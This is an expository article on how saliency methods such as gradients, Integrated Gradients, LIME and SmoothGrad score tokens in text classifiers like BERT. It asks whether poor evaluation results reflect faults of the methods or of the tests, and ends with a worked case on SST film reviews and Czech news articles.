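# Saliency methods on text classifiers: is a poor score the fault of the method or of the evaluation?

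## What saliency scores are and what goes into testing them

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a trained model's prediction. In text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. A text classifier sorts texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative", and developers use the highlights to check whether it relies on something it should not. Researchers also call these methods feature attribution or input salience.

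Different methods often highlight different words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to one sentence from a film review. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, which they had trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Gradient size gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspects that the classifier has tied certain names to a label could therefore find evidence for or against the suspicion, depending on the method used.

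Disagreement on this scale is common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six methods on a news classifier built on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They compared the eleven top-scored words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both rankings. Some pairs agreed more when order was ignored. The plain gradient and gradient times input, for example, shared 61% of their top eleven words. The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work.

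### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $x$ for the whole sequence. From $x$ the classifier computes a logit $f_c(x)$ for class $c$, a number that can take any value, and with two classes the sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

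$$p_c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f_c(x)}}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$ is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes and everything else stays fixed. The gradient describes only very small changes, which is a little awkward for text, because a small step from the embedding of "good" nearly always leads to a point that doesn't represent any word.

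One can also take the gradient of the probability, which by the chain rule equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p_c(1-p_c)$. That factor is the same for every token, so it cannot change how gradients rank them. Accordingly, Bastings and colleagues found little difference between using the logit and using the probability, except with Integrated Gradients, which combines gradients from many points, and the factor differs from point to point.

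### Five ways to score a token

**The plain gradient.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, brought this method over from image recognition. Their reasoning was that near the input a complicated model behaves roughly like a linear one, with the gradient as its weights. Since the gradient of a token is a vector and a highlight needs one number, a further step, the reduction, has to turn the one into the other. A common choice is the vector's length:

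$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

Li and colleagues used absolute values, while some later studies use the signed mean of the entries. SmoothGrad averages the same gradient over copies of the input with random noise added.

The same paper contains an early case of a saliency method going wrong. When a simple recurrent network classified the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. But the network classified the full sentence as very negative and confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have led to the negative classification. This is only one sentence, but the argument doesn't depend on human opinion about which words should matter. On an LSTM trained for the same task, the gradients did emphasise the first clause.

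**Gradient times input.** In a linear model people inspect each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. The counterpart for a network is the dot product of gradient and embedding:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

This score, the dot product of a token's gradient and embedding, can be negative, so it can reverse a ranking based on gradient length. Suppose one token has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (−1, 1), and another has gradient (1, 0) and embedding (1, 1). The first token ranks higher by gradient length (5 against 1) but lower by dot product (−7 against 1). A word like "eastwood" can therefore be at the top of one list and the bottom of the other without an error in either calculation. A long gradient means that the output is sensitive to changes in the token's embedding, whatever their direction, while a negative dot product means that, to a first approximation,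 the embedding lowers the output for the class.

**Integrated Gradients.** The two formulas above use the gradient at the input only, and there the output may have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ no credit for an output that would have been 0 without it. Their remedy is to choose a neutral baseline $b$, average the gradients along the straight line from $b$ to the input, and multiply by the distance travelled:

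$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$, a property called completeness. This property fixes the total but not how it is divided among tokens. For text, the baseline may be a row of zeros or the embedding of a padding or mask token.

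**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random sets of words from the text and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its saliency score.

**KernelSHAP**, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly deleted copies of the input, but it derives the weights of the copies from game theory, whereas LIME sets them by rule of thumb. Each word's score approximates its Shapley value, which is the change in the classifier's output when the word is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

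### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

A claim that one saliency method is better than another has to specify the quality being compared. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often confused: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge relies on reasoning the model never used, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst outcome.

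An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because the better-looking highlights accompany the correct predictions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human-supplied labels, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would not need the explanation.

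Nobody can look up which words a classifier relied on, even though a developer can read every number in the network and repeat every step of the calculation. BERT has more than a hundred million such numbers, and no list of important words is among them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth. It can mean the features that really determine the label in the world, or the features that influence the model's prediction, whether sensible or not. A test of faithfulness needs the second kind. The two sets of features can differ greatly. For example, Bastings and colleagues point to earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

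The obvious test is to remove a word and see how the prediction changes. With real data, something has to replace the word, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that the resulting input may be out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then change because the text is unusual rather than because the word mattered.

Even when a model is completely transparent, there can be more than one defensible way to assign scores to its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each variable one half, because the output stays at 0 unless both increase from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*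 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. A score is meaningful only if we specify what "absent" means and what the input is compared with.

### What a published score depends on

An evaluation has five parts: the saliency method, its settings, the trained model, a reference answer and a metric. Changing any of them can change the result.

Settings include the reduction, the baseline and the number of samples. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes how a careless default baseline can make Integrated Gradients miss important features in X-ray images. The usual baseline is all zeros, which is black, and the formula multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a black pixel scores zero even if it shows a fracture. On text, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts (artificial tokens that decide the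 label) in film reviews. With logits as the output, Integrated Gradients on BERT ranked a single planted token first in 29% of cases when the baseline was zeros and in 71% when it was the embedding of the mask token. Reporting only the result for the zero baseline would have made the method look much worse than it was.

Test results also depend on the trained model. In the same experiments, gradient times input did well on LSTMs and poorly on BERT, while the length of the gradient did the reverse. How long a model has trained can also affect the results. Bartička (2023), in *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, found that overfitting harmed gradient-based methods but hardly affected KernelSHAP.

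The reference answer is the set or ranking of tokens that the test treats as correct. It may come from annotators, word lists or a planted shortcut. Removal metrics don't use a reference answer and instead measure how the model's output changes when the top-scored words are removed. According to Bastings and colleagues, the substitutes researchers have used for the ground truth have included human reasoning, gradients, the model's internal representations, changes in probability and simpler stand-in models. These substitutes led to conflicting recommendations.

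Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three popular measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the top-scored tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are kept. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the change in output under a chosen set of perturbations. They prove that any two of these measures can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that this disagreement is mostly not measurement error. A highlighted set of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words would be enough to produce it, and a list of scores does not show which is meant. If they are right, a low score can be accurate but measure a property that the method was never meant to capture.

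A saliency method can do poorly on a test for four reasons. In a *method failure*, the saliency scores misrepresent what the model uses under every reasonable setting of the method. In an *evaluation failure*, even correct saliency scores would do poorly on the test. The method may also have been run with a bad setting when a better one would work well, or it may be normally sound but break down because the model was badly trained.

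Suppose annotators had marked only the adjectives in the "eastwood" sentence, and the length of the gradient scored badly against their marks. The classifier may make no use of the name, and gradients would mislead however they were reduced to a score. Another reduction might have ranked the adjectives highest. Overfitting may have left this particular copy of BERT with erratic gradients, in which case a second training run would give a cleaner picture. Or the classifier may really rely on the name, so that the method has found what a developer would want to know and the annotators' marks have counted it as a mistake. The published number would be the same in all four cases. The causes can also occur together, and a flawed test can raise a method's score as well as lower it.

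The definition of method failure depends on which settings count as "reasonable". A defender of a method can always propose one more setting, so the definition is useful only if the range of settings is fixed before anyone sees the results. The definition also needs to allow some error before scores count as "misreporting" the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a strict standard would fail every method on some input. They call instead for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

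Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2017. They reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a fault in the method from a fault in the model or from artifacts of perturbing the data. They therefore derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. The axioms rule out some methods, but Integrated Gradients satisfies them with any baseline, including the one that found the planted token only 29% of the time. Choosing a baseline therefore still requires experiments, and showing that an experiment is fair requires scores already known to be correct, which an ordinary trained network does not provide.

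## How SmoothGrad works on text and which settings change its scores

SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of an input with random noise added. A user has to choose how much noise to add, how many copies to average, how to reduce each token's averaged gradient to one number, and whether to multiply by the embedding. SmoothGrad's inventors made these choices by eye for photographs. Some of the choices have very different effects on text. For example, one common reduction makes every score on BERT zero, apart from rounding error.

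### The algorithm

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated why gradient maps of image classifiers look speckled. They gradually changed one photograph in a random direction, by too little for anyone to notice, and tracked the gradient for a single pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the pixel's gradient varied widely. They concluded that the gradient at a single input is less meaningful than an average over nearby inputs.

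On text the procedure is as follows.

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the text.
2. Add a random number to every entry of every embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the classifier on the noisy embeddings and compute the gradient of the class logit at each token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients for each token, and average them entry by entry.
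5. Reduce each token's averaged gradient to one score.

Steps 2 to 4 give, for token $i$,

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon^{(k)}$ is the noise in copy $k$. In the base version of BERT an embedding has 768 entries, so a sentence of 20 tokens needs 15,360 random numbers for each copy.

SmoothGrad computes each word's score from gradients at that word. Despite its name, it has no step that smooths scores across neighbouring words. In "The film was not good", the score for "good" comes from $n$ gradients at "good" and none at "not". Noise on "not" still affects that score indirectly, because the network combines tokens before it classifies, so the gradient at "good" depends on the embedding of "not".

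### What the average computes

Differentiating first and averaging afterwards gives the same result as averaging first and differentiating afterwards. With many copies, SmoothGrad therefore approaches

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

Here $f_\sigma$ is a smoothed copy of the model, whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over all noisy versions of $x$. SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of $f_\sigma$.

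The function $f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(100x)$, a straight line with a fast ripple, shows the effect. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but it makes the slope, $1 + 10\cos(100x)$, swing between −9 and 11. A plain gradient is the slope at the input, so it can fall anywhere in that range. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ shrinks the ripple's contribution by a factor of more than 250,000, so SmoothGrad returns almost exactly 1, the slope of the line.

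The identity holds only for signed gradients. If the software takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, the same example gives about 6.4, which mostly measures the ripple and is not the slope of the smoothed function. Taking the absolute value after averaging removes the sign but still gives the size of the gradient of $f_\sigma$. Two programs that are both described as running SmoothGrad with absolute values can therefore compute different quantities.

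*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expands SmoothGrad's average into a series of higher derivatives at the input and concludes that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. Such a series describes a function well only where the function has no kinks. Many image networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and a series taken at a point inside one piece contains no information about the kinks nearby. The identity above is safer to rely on because it needs no series and covers functions with kinks.

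**The link to LIME.** The gradient of $f_\sigma$ can also be written without any gradient of the model:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

An entry gets a high score if the output tends to be high when the noise on that entry is high. The score is also the entry's slope in a linear regression fitted to the model's outputs on the noisy copies. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used this fact to prove that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give identical scores when the number of copies is large. Their variant, Continuous LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, weights all copies equally and fits an ordinary linear model.

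The result applies to Continuous LIME, which slightly changes each of the 768 numbers in an embedding and never removes a word. Ordinary LIME deletes whole words, so SmoothGrad is not a shortcut to it on text. The two versions of LIME can disagree about a word whose removal would change the prediction but whose embedding can change slightly without affecting it.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved a bound on how much the scores can differ between two nearby inputs. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to $\sigma$, so more noise guarantees more stable scores. But stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. With enough noise, the classifier's output hardly depends on the text, so the scores become very stable and nearly zero.

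If SmoothGrad explains $f_\sigma$, it explains the original classifier only to the extent that the two behave alike. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call $f_\sigma$ a surrogate and define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the surrogate and the original, summed over the data. They could not measure the gap directly, so they used the change in how rapidly the scores vary from pixel to pixel as a stand-in. SmoothGrad lowered this rate of variation from 0.390 to 0.286 on a convolutional image network with sharp-edged activation functions, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 on the same kind of network with smooth activation functions, and from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer.

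The stand-in depends on neighbouring pixels and has no obvious counterpart in a sentence, so the gap may not be small on text, even though BERT is also a transformer and has a smooth activation function. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even on the levelled-off function from the previous section, where it fails.

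The concern behind the measure is still sound. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that speckled maps might be accurate, because scattered pixels might really decide the classification. If a text classifier depended on tiny differences between embeddings, smoothing would hide this. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed that smoothing can make one model's map look more like another's. They compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary image classifier with the plain gradients of a different classifier, trained to ignore small changes in pixels. In one example, the similarity (1 means identical) rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.67 with 50 noisy copies and 0.74 with 800. They warn that this could mislead users. The identity explains why the similarity rises, since a model trained to ignore small changes resembles a smoothed one.

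### How much noise an embedding can take

Smilkov and colleagues expressed the noise as a share of the range of the input values:

$$\sigma = \text{noise level} \times (x_{\max} - x_{\min})$$

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* compared saliency maps at different noise levels and found that 10% to 20% gave the best compromise between a clean map and a recognisable object, though the best level varied with the image. Bartička applied the formula to text and tried noise levels of 5%, 15% and 25%.

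The formula sets the noise on each entry of an embedding, but the noise adds up over hundreds of entries. A noise vector with $d$ independent entries of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 768$ this is $27.7\sigma$, and it varies very little from one draw to the next.

BERT's embeddings are short by comparison. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports an average length of 0.95 for the hundred most frequent words, 1.04 and 1.22 for the next two frequency groups, and 1.45 for the rarest group. The entries of an embedding with length 1.22 have a typical size of about 0.044.

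The range $x_{\max} - x_{\min}$ is an assumption here. If the entries followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.044, the range over a 20-token sentence would be about 0.35. A single outlying entry could make it much wider, so the table also shows a range of 1.

| Noise level | Length of noise if the range is 0.35 (assumed) | Length of noise if the range is 1 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
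| 5% | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 2.77 |
| 15% | 1.45 | 4.16 |
| 20% | 1.94 | 5.54 |
| 25% | 2.42 | 6.93 |

With the narrow range, 10% noise has the same norm as the embedding of a very common word, and 15% noise has the same norm as the embedding of a rare one. With the wide range, 5% noise is enough to match the norm of most embeddings.

Noise levels that suit images can be too high for text because pixel values and embedding entries are distributed differently. Pixels spread evenly between black and white have a standard deviation of 0.29 times their range, compared with about one eighth for the normally distributed entries above. Noise at the 15% level is therefore about half as large as the typical variation among pixels, but larger than the typical variation among embedding entries. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to be alike, so a network can average out some of the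 noise on them, whereas each token has only one embedding.

The length of the noise alone can exaggerate the damage, though. In 768 dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it seldom moves one token towards another. If we again assume a value and place all other tokens at a distance of 1, the noise has to move more than 0.5 towards one of them to make it the nearest token. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.05$, a move of 0.5 is ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. At $\sigma = 0.25$ it is only two, so about 2.3% of the vocabulary, or almost 700 of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, would be closer to the noisy point than the original token.

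A noise vector can thus be longer than an embedding and still leave the token identifiable in principle. One can check whether a trained classifier still identifies it by running the classifier on the noisy copies and counting how often its prediction matches the one for the clean text. If the predictions on noisy copies are close to chance, the averaged gradient describes how the model behaves on inputs it cannot classify.

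Using a single $\sigma$ for all tokens is also questionable. The same noise is about 1.5 times as large relative to the embedding for a very common word as for a rare one, and common words also have closer neighbours. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) describes a noise generator that was trained together with a question-answering model and learned to perturb rare words more than common ones. A uniform $\sigma$ may therefore be too strong for "not" but acceptable for "dreadful".

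Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of the five choices that define an attribution method, and they ask studies to report it. For SmoothGrad on text, readers can work out $\sigma$ only if a study gives the noise level, the range, and whether that range covers a token, a sentence or the whole vocabulary.

### How many copies to average

The number of copies $n$ affects only the precision of SmoothGrad's estimate. The random error of each averaged entry shrinks with the square root of $n$, so going from 50 copies to 200 halves it. Smilkov and colleagues noticed little visible change beyond 50. Agarwal and colleagues derived an upper limit on the number of copies needed, which grows with the square of the largest gradient but only with the logarithm of the number of entries. In their experiments on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, far fewer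 copies than this limit were enough, and fewer were needed when there was less noise.

Maps that look stable can still differ in detail. Bansal and colleagues compared maps made with 50 and with 800 copies. The pixel-by-pixel difference was more than five times as large for an ordinary classifier as for one trained to ignore small changes. They also found the maps highly sensitive to $\sigma$. Average accuracy over a whole dataset did not reveal this instability in individual explanations, so readers can miss it when a study reports only averages.

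On text, random error also inflates the score if the score is the length of the averaged gradient. Computing the length squares the errors in the gradient's 768 entries, so they add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a token's true averaged gradient has length 1 and the random part of each single gradient has length 10. The computed length is then about 2.4 with $n = 20$ copies, 1.7 with 50 and 1.4 with 100. Tokens with erratic gradients are therefore overrated when $n$ is small, and they can lose rank as $n$ grows even though the model has not changed.

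### Noisy embeddings and real words

A noisy embedding matches no token in the vocabulary, so every noisy copy is out-of-distribution to some degree. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because most points on the straight line between a baseline and a word's embedding do not match a token either.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line used in integrated gradients with a path that stays near real words. Starting from the input word, the algorithm searches the nearest vocabulary words for one that lies roughly in the direction of the baseline. It then adjusts any entries in that word's embedding that would move the wrong way, since every entry has to progress steadily from one end of the path to the other. It uses the adjusted embedding as the next point on the path and repeats the search from the word just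 found.

They tested two versions of the search on BERT with SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word was 0.302 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, 0.249 for the first version and 0.173 for the second. SmoothGrad's copies are 0.48 away from their own tokens when the noise is at the 5% level with the narrow range above. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 for ordinary Integrated Gradients to 0.292 for the first version and 0.272 for the second. Discretized Integrated Gradients did better than the other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

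It is less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. In the BERT test, the version whose points lay closer to words had lower comprehensiveness. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between distance and one of the removal metrics averaged only 0.32, and it was −0.68 for one model on one dataset. Sanyal and Ren themselves call the relation weak. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) argues that the intermediate points in Sanyal and Ren's method can still lie far from both the input word and the baseline, and proposes another way to choose them.

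Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, used real texts as neighbours instead. Their method finds texts in the dataset that the classifier represents similarly in one of its hidden layers and computes token scores for all of them. It then raises the score of a token in the original text if similar tokens scored highly in the neighbouring texts. This avoids the problem of meaningless embeddings because all the inputs are real sentences.

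A new problem replaces it. A word's score now depends partly on what the model did with other texts. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not harm faithfulness, because the model learned from the same dataset. That argument is not convincing, because a classifier may rely on "plot" in one review and ignore it in another that contains a clearer signal. Scores borrowed from other texts would blur this difference.

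The gain was also small. On SST-2, Zhang and colleagues measured how well token scores correlated with the strength of sentiment annotators had assigned to each word. The plain gradient reached 0.441, SmoothGrad 0.484 and the new method 0.494. They had built the new method on top of SmoothGrad for this task, so most of the improvement over the plain gradient came from random noise and only 0.010 from real neighbours. On one dataset for finding the names involved in a relation, SmoothGrad scored slightly below the plain gradient (0.664 against 0.670), while the new method reached 0.724. Both tests compare scores with human labels, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

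*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two more methods related to SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad adds noise to the model's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad adds it to both.

### Reducing a gradient to one score

After SmoothGrad averages the gradients, each token has a vector of 768 numbers, and the way this vector is reduced to a single score can reverse the ranking of two tokens. For example, suppose two tokens have the four-entry gradients A = (0.9, −0.9, 0.1, −0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Summing the entries ranks B higher (0.4 versus 0), while taking the L2 norm ranks A higher (about 1.28 versus 0.2).

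| Reduction | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.1 | B |
| Length (L2 norm) | 1.28 | 0.2 | A |

The length measures sensitivity to changes in any direction, while the signed mean measures sensitivity only to raising every entry by the same amount. Raising a pixel's red, green and blue values equally makes it brighter, but the same change to an embedding has no comparable meaning.

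On BERT, the entries of the gradient with respect to a word embedding sum to zero, so scoring words by that sum gives every word a score of zero. The model adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word embedding and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. If we add 0.01 to every entry of a word embedding, the mean also rises by 0.01, the normalisation subtracts it again, and the rest of the network receives the same vector as before. The output does not change, so its rate of change in that direction, which equals the sum of the gradient's entries, is zero.

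At BERT's word embeddings, the entries of every token's gradient therefore add up to zero, as they do in A. This is true of each noisy copy and of their average, so a signed mean computed there contains only rounding errors. Such scores may still do slightly better than chance, because rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradients are larger, but their signs are uninformative. Bartička's thesis describes gradients taken at the word embeddings and averaged with their signs, so the result applies there if the code feeds in the embeddings before the normalisation. The result does not apply to gradients taken after the normalisation, or to models without this step.

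Absolute values avoid the cancellation but lose the sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the images. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign of the gradient is informative. In photographs, a ball gives opposite signs depending on whether it is darker or brighter than its background, and absolute values produced clearer maps. A later section covers planted-shortcut tests that measured how much the reduction matters for BERT on text.

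A token's gradient entries can also cancel when SmoothGrad averages them across noisy copies, before the gradient is reduced to a single score. Suppose a token's gradient is (0.8, −0.6) in one copy and (−0.6, 0.8) in another. Each gradient has length 1, but their average is (0.1, 0.1), with length about 0.14. A token can therefore get a low SmoothGrad score even if the output reacts strongly to it in every copy.

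The low score is right for the smoothed model, because the output has little consistent slope at that token. But a user may want to know how strongly the output reacts in either direction, and two variants of SmoothGrad measure that.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares every entry of every gradient before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(g^{(k)}\big)^2$$

VarGrad takes the variance of each entry across the copies:

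$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(g^{(k)} - \bar g\big)^2$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is one entry of the gradient in copy $k$, and $\bar g$ is its average over the copies. SmoothGrad-Squared, the mean of the squares, equals the square of the SmoothGrad average plus the variance, which is VarGrad. In the example, SmoothGrad-Squared sums to 1.00 over the two entries, with 0.02 from the squared SmoothGrad average and 0.98 from VarGrad.

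In a linear model the gradient is the same in every copy, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, even the one that decides the output. When a model is nearly linear around the input, VarGrad measures how much the function curves rather than how steep it is. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks features correctly in a linear model, but on the line with the ripple it returns 51, of which 1 comes from the line and 50 from the ripple. A high score can therefore mean either that a word matters or that the gradient fluctuates near it. Squaring also removes the sign, so neither variant can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

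### Multiplying by the input

Many implementations finish in the same way as gradient times input, but with the averaged gradient:

$$s_i = \bar g_i \cdot x_i$$

The dot product also reduces each word's smoothed gradient to a single number, but it uses the direction of the word's own embedding instead of the arbitrary direction of the signed mean. The score is then the rate at which the smoothed output changes as that embedding grows longer. The entries need not cancel, and the sign is meaningful again because a positive score means that lengthening the embedding raises the smoothed output.

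Smilkov and colleagues were ambivalent about multiplying the gradients by the input. They accepted the argument from linear models and found that multiplying produces sharper maps on images. But some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradients contain none. Black pixels coded as 0 also drop out of the map, as they do with Integrated Gradients and a black baseline.

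On text, the length of a token's embedding has a similar influence on its score. With the same gradient length and the same angle between gradient and embedding, a token from the rarest group scores about one and a half times as high as one of the hundred most common. Bartička suggests that multiplying by the embedding helps because important words have longer embeddings. If so, part of the improvement comes from embedding lengths, which are the same in every sentence, however the classifier uses the word. Running the method on a model with random weights can separate this part from the part that depends on what the classifier learned.

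BERT adds position and segment vectors to each word's embedding, and its layer normalisation then removes the overall scale of the sum by dividing by the standard deviation. Lengthening the embedding therefore has an effect only relative to what was added to it. Plain gradient times input measures how the output changes as the embedding grows relative to the position and segment vectors. This is a rather odd quantity, and may be one reason why the method did poorly on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests of Bastings and colleagues. SmoothGrad also adds noise, and a longer embedding stands out more clearly from it, so the score partly measures how the output changes as the word becomes easier to recognise. That is much closer to measuring what the classifier would do without the word.

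## A worked case: SmoothGrad on English film reviews and Czech news

Bartička's 2023 master's thesis tested SmoothGrad on seven text classifiers and scored tokens in two ways. One version took the signed mean of each token's averaged gradient and did slightly worse than the plain gradient on six of the seven. The other multiplied the averaged gradient by the token's embedding and was among the best methods in the study. Bartička blamed the poor result on the design of the datasets and metrics. The published figures allow a fairly direct test of that claim, because both versions were evaluated with the same texts, classifiers, reference answers and metrics.

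The thesis extends a 2022 conference paper by Bartička, Pražák and colleagues, *Evaluating Attribution Methods for Explainable NLP with Transformers*, which used the same two collections of text. They found the results "reasonably consistent" across models and datasets, and took this as a sign that the datasets and metrics were suitable for evaluating saliency methods. This is weak evidence, since a flaw common to both tests would also produce consistent results.

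### The texts and their reference answers

The English texts are sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the source of the SST-2 dataset. Annotators had rated the sentiment of each sentence, and of the words and phrases in it, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Bartička dropped the neutral sentences, which left 1,821 for testing, and used the word ratings as the reference answer. Bartička subtracted 0.5 from each rating, so that negative words fell below zero, and flipped all the signs if the sentence as a whole was negative. The words that agree most strongly with the sentence's overall sentiment therefore rank highest in the reference.

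These ratings ignore context. "Good" keeps its positive rating in "not good", so it ranks near the bottom in a negative sentence. Bartička acknowledged this and expected the effect to be small, but did not measure it. The ratings also come from people, so agreement with them mainly shows plausibility.

The Czech texts in the thesis are news agency articles from a collection that Král and Lenc (2017) published in *Czech Text Document Corpus v 2.0*. The collection has 11,955 articles averaging 277 words, plus a smaller development set, on which Bartička evaluated the saliency methods. Journalists at the agency assigned each article to one or more of 60 categories, such as politics or weather, with an average of 2.55 per article. Like Král and Lenc, the thesis uses the 37 most frequent categories for classification.

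Nobody had marked the important words in these articles, but each article came with a list of keywords added by hand. To find out which keywords belonged to which category, Bartička computed their pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(c; k) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid k)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of articles in category $c$, and $p(c \mid k)$ is the share among articles with keyword $k$. The thesis kept keywords with a PMI of at least 2, so the category is at least four times as common among articles with the keyword as among all articles. If 5% of all articles are about football, a keyword qualifies for football when at least 20% of the articles with that keyword are about football.

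This cut-off is stricter for common categories. If a category covers a quarter of all articles, a keyword can reach a PMI of 2 only if it never occurs outside the category. Bartička found that a slightly higher cut-off, at the 75th percentile of all PMI values, would have left one large category without any keywords.

The procedure produced 6,730 keyword-category pairs. It ignored multi-word keywords and reduced the rest to their stems so that inflected forms would match. On average, an article contained about six different keywords for the category in question. These keywords are good evidence of what the article is about, but a classifier may have recognised an article on ice hockey by the name of a club that is not among them.

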